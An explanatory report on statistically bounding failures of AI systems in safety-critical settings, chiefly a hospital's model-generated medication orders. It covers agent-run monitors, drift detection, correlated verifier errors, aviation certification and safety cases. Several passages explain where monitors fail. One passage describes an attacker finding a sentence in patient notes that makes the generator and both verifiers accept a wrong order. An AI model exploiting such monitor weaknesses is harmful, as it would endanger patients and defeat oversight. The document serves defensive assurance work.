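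The swapped monitor clears runs instead of flagging them. In the example with good and bad marks, each good mark now multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each bad mark multiplies it by 0.25. The monitor clears a run when the ratio reaches 20, and it wrongly clears at most 5% of failing runs. But reaching 20 takes at least eight good marks, so the monitor can never clear a five-step run, and a pharmacist would have to review every run of that length.

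Finding enough failures is the larger obstacle. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures takes at least 59 failing runs. If one run in 10,000 fails, the hospital would have to label about 590,000 runs to find that many. It could plant errors instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to errors like the planted ones.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds both the chance that a monitor stops a successful run and the chance that a failing run is still going at a given step. A program learns a set of readable rules from recorded runs, with conditions such as repeated failed actions or too few edits. At each step, a bet gains value if any rule applies and loses value otherwise, and the monitor stops the run when the bet reaches 1/α. The theorem guarantees both bounds with high probability over the recorded runs.

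Each limit is the sum of an allowance for imperfect rules and an error from the bet. Lowering α reduces false alarms but weakens the limit on misses until it guarantees nothing. The theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with recorded runs that had the same outcome, and that the learned monitor is *stable*, meaning that replacing some of the recorded runs would rarely change its behaviour by much.

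The experimenters tested the monitor on a coding agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B, using 180 software-repair tasks for learning and 120 for evaluation. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, which saved 34% of the tokens. They had allowed the monitor to miss up to 60% of failures, so the theorem could not have guaranteed catching more than about 40%. With only 22 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 32%, at 95% confidence.

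The monitor stopped one failing run and one successful run at step 73. The rules had applied at every step of both runs until then, so the evidence was identical and no threshold could have separated them. The monitor also never acted before step 50, which is too late if a system sends out its order at step five.

### Predicting a violation from a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict violations early enough to prevent them. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and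 intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

Suppose a robot that is cooking finishes safely 80% of the time and leaves the kitchen 20% of the time. Once outside, it returns 90% of the time and stays away too long 10% of the time. If a and b are the probabilities of an eventual violation from inside and outside the kitchen, then

a = 0.2b and b = 0.1 + 0.9a,

which gives a = 2.4% and b = 12.2%. At θ = 90%, the monitor intervenes whenever the robot leaves the kitchen.

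These predictions are only as accurate as the chain. If the 10% came from two violations in 20 departures, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, and the predicted risk outside the kitchen could be from 1.5% to 37%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating such a risk to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 185 to 1,016 recorded runs in their driving tests. For the household tasks, a stronger version of the guarantee takes 530 to about 100,000 runs. They used 30 runs per scenario or task to test whether the warnings were useful with little data. Even an error of 10 percentage points would be far too large for a system that should fail at most once in 10,000 uses.

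The guarantee covers errors in estimating the chain's probabilities but not errors from a badly chosen set of states, which more data would not fix. For example, a chain for medication orders that leaves out kidney function assigns a healthy patient and one with kidney failure to the same state.

In a driving simulator, the monitor at θ = 0.3 warned of the violation in all seven test scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate a prediction, so the shortest warning was useless. Stricter thresholds gave longer warnings in some scenarios, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

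Without a monitor, a household agent built on GPT-4o mini completed 59.4% of tasks, and 40.6% ended unsafely. Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 cut the unsafe share to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. When the agent was instead warned and allowed to revise its plan, 14.1% of tasks ended unsafely and 47.7% were completed.

### When harmful runs are rare

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is true.

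This does not contradict the 1% bound, which is a share of harmless runs and not a share of alarms.

The Chinese hospital handled about 213,000 prescriptions in two months. At these rates, its pharmacists would see about 35 false alarms a day and one true alarm every three days. They might start dismissing alarms out of habit, and if they dismissed one true alarm in ten, the share of harmful prescriptions caught would fall from 95% to 85.5%.

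For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 31,500 harmless runs without a false alarm. Harmless runs are easy to find, so collecting that many is more practical than collecting 59 harmful ones. However, a threshold that strict will usually miss more failures.

### Detecting drift across many runs

Calibrated alarms stay valid only while new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. To check for a change, a hospital can have pharmacists grade a random sample of the checker's responses and use the grades to bet that the failure rate has risen. If the accepted rate is 1% and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 2%, each failure doubles the stake and each correct response multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. As long as the rate stays at or below 1%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching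 20 times its starting value.

After the failure rate rises to 2%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.0039 per graded response. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, so detection takes about 765 graded responses. The table gives the delay for several changes, assuming that the change happens when the bet starts and that the bet is tuned to the new rate.

| Change in failure rate | Graded responses before an alarm | Failures among them |
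|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 21 | 2 |
| 1% to 2% | 765 | 15 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,100 | 2 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 77,500 | 16 |

A long good period lengthens the delay, because the stake shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 responses at a 1% failure rate, the stake has typically fallen to about 0.04, and recovering that loss takes about 800 more responses after the change. Engineers can avoid this by restarting the bet at 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

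With restarts, a threshold of 100,000 ensures an average of at least 100,000 graded responses between false alarms. Detecting a rise in the checker's error rate from 1% to 2% then takes about 2,900 graded responses. If pharmacists grade 100 a day, detection takes 29 days. In that time, the Chinese hospital would issue about 103,000 prescriptions, and the checker would make about 1,000 extra errors.

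Schirmer and colleagues cite some tests for drift that need labels and others that don't. One approach, the *conformal test martingale*, ranks each new case's score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, as in conformal prediction, and the program bets that some ranks are coming up too often. It can use every prescription without waiting for a pharmacist's grade, so it may react within a day when a new children's ward opens. It may also react to a harmless change, such as a new layout for patient notes. If a new guideline lowers the maximum dose of a drug, the prescriptions and their scores may look unchanged, so only newly graded responses would show that the checker is now wrong.

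## How can a bound for the whole system be assembled without assuming independence?

A hospital may have a bound for each part of its checker but none for the parts working together. If two layers each miss 1 faulty order in 100, the share that both miss can be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. If their errors were independent, it would be 1 in 10,000, but a correlation of only ρ = 0.1 between them raises it to about 11 in 10,000.

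One rule for combining the layers holds whatever the dependence:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last factor is the second layer's miss rate on faulty orders that the first layer missed. The engineer has to measure it on those orders, which are scarce, rather than in a separate test of the second layer. If the second layer catches all 59 in a sample of 59, the factor is at most 5%, at 95% confidence. Finding 59 takes about 5,900 faulty orders.

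### An allowance for shared causes

Engineers who build redundant valves and sensors rarely have that much data either. They use a *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. For two components that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

At p = 1 in 100 and β = 10%, this gives 10.8 in 10,000, almost the same as the result for ρ = 0.1. When failures are rare, the first term dominates, so a second component can reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most 1/β.

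Govardhan Rao's *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2026) traces the β-factor method to the nuclear industry in 1974. Few plants have records of shared failures, so IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions about eight kinds of defence. The analyst converts the total score into a value of β. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the standard's values range from 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment.

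Field data suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment. Govardhan Rao, by contrast, argues that the checklist often gives needlessly cautious values, and also finds that shared failures on railways come mainly from operation, while the checklist concentrates on design.

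Neither set of numbers was meant for language models. In Chen's test of 67 models on competition maths, every other model also failed on nearly a third of the problems the best model got wrong. Any model paired with the best one would therefore have shared at least that fraction of its errors, so β was effectively above 30%. An engineer who took 5% from the checklist would expect adding a second model to reduce errors by a factor of up to 20, but in this test the reduction could have been at most about threefold.

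In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand advises analysts to look for similarities, such as shared design, software, staff or procedures. For model calls, the list should also include a shared model family, prompt and package insert. The list helps an engineer find shared causes to remove, but it would be a poor basis for a numerical estimate.

### A tested channel and a simple one

There is one design in which multiplying two separate probabilities is sound. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex, so it certainly has faults, and testing shows that it fails with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults that matter. Let p_B be the probability that it has at least one. Then

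P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The proof assumes pessimistically that any fault in B makes it fail whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails on this input and B is faulty. Whether B is faulty was settled when its programmers finished it, so it is the same for every input. If we know the probability that A fails on an input and the probability that B is faulty, then A's failure on one input gives no further information about whether B is faulty, and the product of the two probabilities is the exact probability of system failure in this pessimistic case.

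This step isn't valid for two complex channels, because they tend to fail on the same hard orders. A fault-free channel handles both hard and easy orders correctly.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance C for causes common to both channels:

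P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

Their example uses 1 in 1,000 for p_A, 1 in 100 for p_B and 1 in 100,000 for C, which gives a total of 2 in 100,000. The value of C matches a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. The total cannot fall below C, so improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 reduces the product of p_A and p_B to 1 in 100 million but leaves the total at about 1 in 100,000.

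The number for p_B is the weakest part of the argument. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible for software with strong evidence such as formal proofs, but they acknowledge that assessors have no experience in estimating p_B. A single relevant failure during assessment also invalidates the claim, and the engineers then have to replace the channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…* to a "quasi-perfect" channel B, whose failure rate might be some tiny ε instead of zero. Adding ε to the bound covers this case.

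Littlewood and Rushby also quote a rule for combining confidence, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Adding the doubts is another use of the union bound, here on the chance that at least one of the claims is false.

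### A medication order from start to finish

Suppose a model turns doctors' notes into medication orders and gets 1 order in 50 wrong. A verifier accepts 1 in 20 of the wrong orders, so 1 order in 1,000 is wrong and accepted. Multiplying these rates is valid without assuming independence, provided that someone measured the 1 in 20 on this model's own errors.

If the system adds a second verifier that also accepts 1 in 20 of the generator's errors when tested alone, the overall error rate depends on how many of the errors that passed the first verifier also pass the second.

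| Surviving errors that pass the second verifier | System failure rate | Failure-free orders needed to demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (independent verifiers) | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

In the middle row, the two verifiers' mistakes on wrong orders have a correlation of 0.47. The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, and those of SynthAVE's judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53. Those figures come from other tasks, but they make the middle row much more plausible than the top one.

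Testing the second verifier separately barely reduces the number of orders the hospital has to grade. To show that the verifier accepts at most 1 in 20 of the surviving errors, the hospital would have to test it on 59 of them, and it would have to catch them all. These errors occur once in 1,000 orders, so collecting 59 would mean grading about 59,000 orders, compared with 60,000 for testing the whole system.

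If the hospital grades 10,000 orders and finds five wrong ones that both verifiers accepted, its best estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 950. Even with no failures, the upper bound would be 3 in 10,000, six times the rate in the top row.

A fixed dose limit would suit Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel. It compares each order's daily dose with a table and blocks anything above the maximum. Suppose the middle row is right and a fifth of the errors that pass both verifiers are doses above the maximum, so that these overdoses occur in 1 order in 10,000. With a 1 in 100 chance that the limit program is faulty and the same allowance of 1 in 100,000 for shared causes, the bound on them falls to about 1 in 90,000. The other four-fifths of the errors, such as a permitted dose of the wrong drug, are unaffected. The total improves only from 5 failures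 in 10,000 orders to 4.1, but the bound on overdoses, one of the most dangerous kinds of error, is about nine times lower.

The allowance for shared causes has to cover a wrong entry in the table and ambiguity in the phrase "a day". It would be far too small if the program took the dose from a model's reading of free text, because one misreading could then both produce the wrong order and keep the limit check from catching it. The program should take the dose from the structured order that the pharmacy will fill.

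The two verifiers reject 195 wrong orders in every 10,000 orders. If rejected orders go to a pharmacist who mistakenly approves 1 in 100 of the wrong ones, that adds about 2 failures per 10,000 orders.

| System | Wrong orders that go through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 200 |
| With one verifier | 10 |
| With two verifiers, half the surviving errors passing the second | 5 |
| With the dose limit as well | 4.1 |
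| Including pharmacists' mistakes on rejected orders | 6.1 |

The rows before the last count a rejected order as safe, which is true only if nobody fills it. If tired pharmacists approve 1 in 20 of the wrong orders they see, they add nearly 10 failures, more than twice as many as the automated checks let through. False rejections make these mistakes more likely. If each verifier rejects 5% of correct orders, up to 980 correct orders in 10,000 reach the pharmacists alongside the 195 wrong ones. The dose limit also rejects some correct orders, since a specialist may have a good reason to exceed the usual maximum.

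Every figure in the last table is an assumed true rate. To turn the total into a bound, the hospital needs an upper bound on each rate it uses, and the chances that these bounds are wrong add up. With five such bounds, each needs 99% confidence for the total to have 95%.

### What voids the bound

Changing the model or prompt creates a new system, so the old figures for the generator and the verifiers no longer apply. The claim about the dose limit still applies because the dose-limit program has not changed, but the claim's allowance for shared causes of failure needs reassessment.

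The hospital may still be able to use some old evidence. Zhao and colleagues extended their conservative Bayesian method to new versions of self-driving cars and to cars that move to new roads. The extension relies on whatever the assessor can justify about how the old and new failure rates compare. In the simplest case, an assessor who is 95% sure that the old version met the bound and 90% sure that the new version is no worse can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets it too. The assessor needs separate evidence for the 90%, and a provider's announcement that the new model scores higher on benchmarks is weak evidence about medication orders.

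A change in the population can raise the failure rate as much, even if the software stays the same. If no kind of order becomes more than w times as common as it was in testing, and each kind fails as often as before, the overall failure rate can grow by a factor of at most w. Suppose orders for children make up 5% of the total and the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. All the failures could be in children's orders, which would then fail at a rate of 1 in 100. If a new ward raises their share to half, w is 10 and the overall rate could reach 1 in 200. Drift detection may reveal such a change, but only after some orders have gone through.

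An attacker removes the limit on w. All the rates above are averages over ordinary orders, while an attacker looks for the worst one. If a certain sentence in a patient's notes makes the generator write a wrong order and makes both verifiers accept it, the attacker can use that sentence every time, and the failure rate on those orders is 100%. Even an attacker who can only repeat ordinary orders has a 50% chance of success within about 1,400 attempts at a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. A correct dose limit still holds, because it blocks every excessive dose regardless of who wrote the note.

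### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation authorities have published some of the most detailed expectations for learned components. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the European regulator, EASA, with the American FAA. Both regulators start from the problem that the usual evidence for software works badly for learned components. For example, certifiers normally ask whether tests have exercised all of the code, but a single test can exercise every neuron in a network.

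EASA instead asks for *learning assurance*, which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Applicants must test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions and provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the model may do on new inputs. They must also document the data and the training, and keep the deployed model fixed. If the hardware or software that runs the model changes, they must analyze which evidence they have to produce again.

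Under these rules, EASA will initially accept only models trained offline by supervised learning (on labelled examples), and none in software at aviation's two highest assurance levels, where failures do the most harm. The rules are also no easier on a learned component just because it is part of a larger system.

The FAA works case by case. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The company deliberately chose a function at a low assurance level so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to use with little risk to flights. It submitted the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with models that stop learning before deployment.

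In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In a 2026 paper, EASA states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions it is meant for. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define that domain. This gap matters because the domain determines which population a failure rate describes.

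A general-purpose language model on a provider's server would have trouble meeting these conditions. Its training goes well beyond labelled examples, its customers can't document the training data, and the provider controls the software that runs it. A fixed open model on the hospital's own machines, like the one in Liu and colleagues' study, would solve only the last of these problems.

### Statistics inside a safety case

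A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As Littlewood and Rushby describe it, developers list the harmful events and a tolerable rate for each, collect evidence, and argue that the evidence supports the claims. A claim about a whole system usually rests on claims about its parts, each with its own argument.

For the medication system, the top claim might be that at most 1 order in 1,000 is wrong and goes through. The statistical evidence is a count of failures in graded orders. The argument also needs evidence that those orders represent next year's, that the graders would have noticed an error, and that something stops the provider from changing the model. It also needs evidence that someone looked for causes of failure that the generator, the verifiers and the dose limit share. A larger test can't settle any of these points, because it would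 repeat any flaw in the original test.

Doubt about the argument raises the overall probability of failure. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the argument is sound and the failure rate is 6.1 in 10,000. If the argument is unsound, suppose the checks are useless and all of the generator's errors, 200 in 10,000, go through. The assessor's overall probability of failure is then 15.8 in 10,000, of which 10 in 10,000 comes from the 5% doubt. More testing within the same argument would barely reduce that doubt. British assessors often refuse to accept any claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for a whole system, partly because some doubt of this kind always remains.

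An incident in 2005 shows how an argument can fail even when the parts meet their specifications. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The aircraft had two fuel computers and used whichever appeared healthier. The one in use was producing the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could signal that they were low, but the warning computer used that signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

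Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check the claims in the safety case, such as a minimum amount of fuel in each tank, rather than the detailed requirements of the component it watches. The hospital's equivalent is to check the dose about to reach the patient. The hospital should also make sure the dose limit can stop an order even when both verifiers have accepted it.
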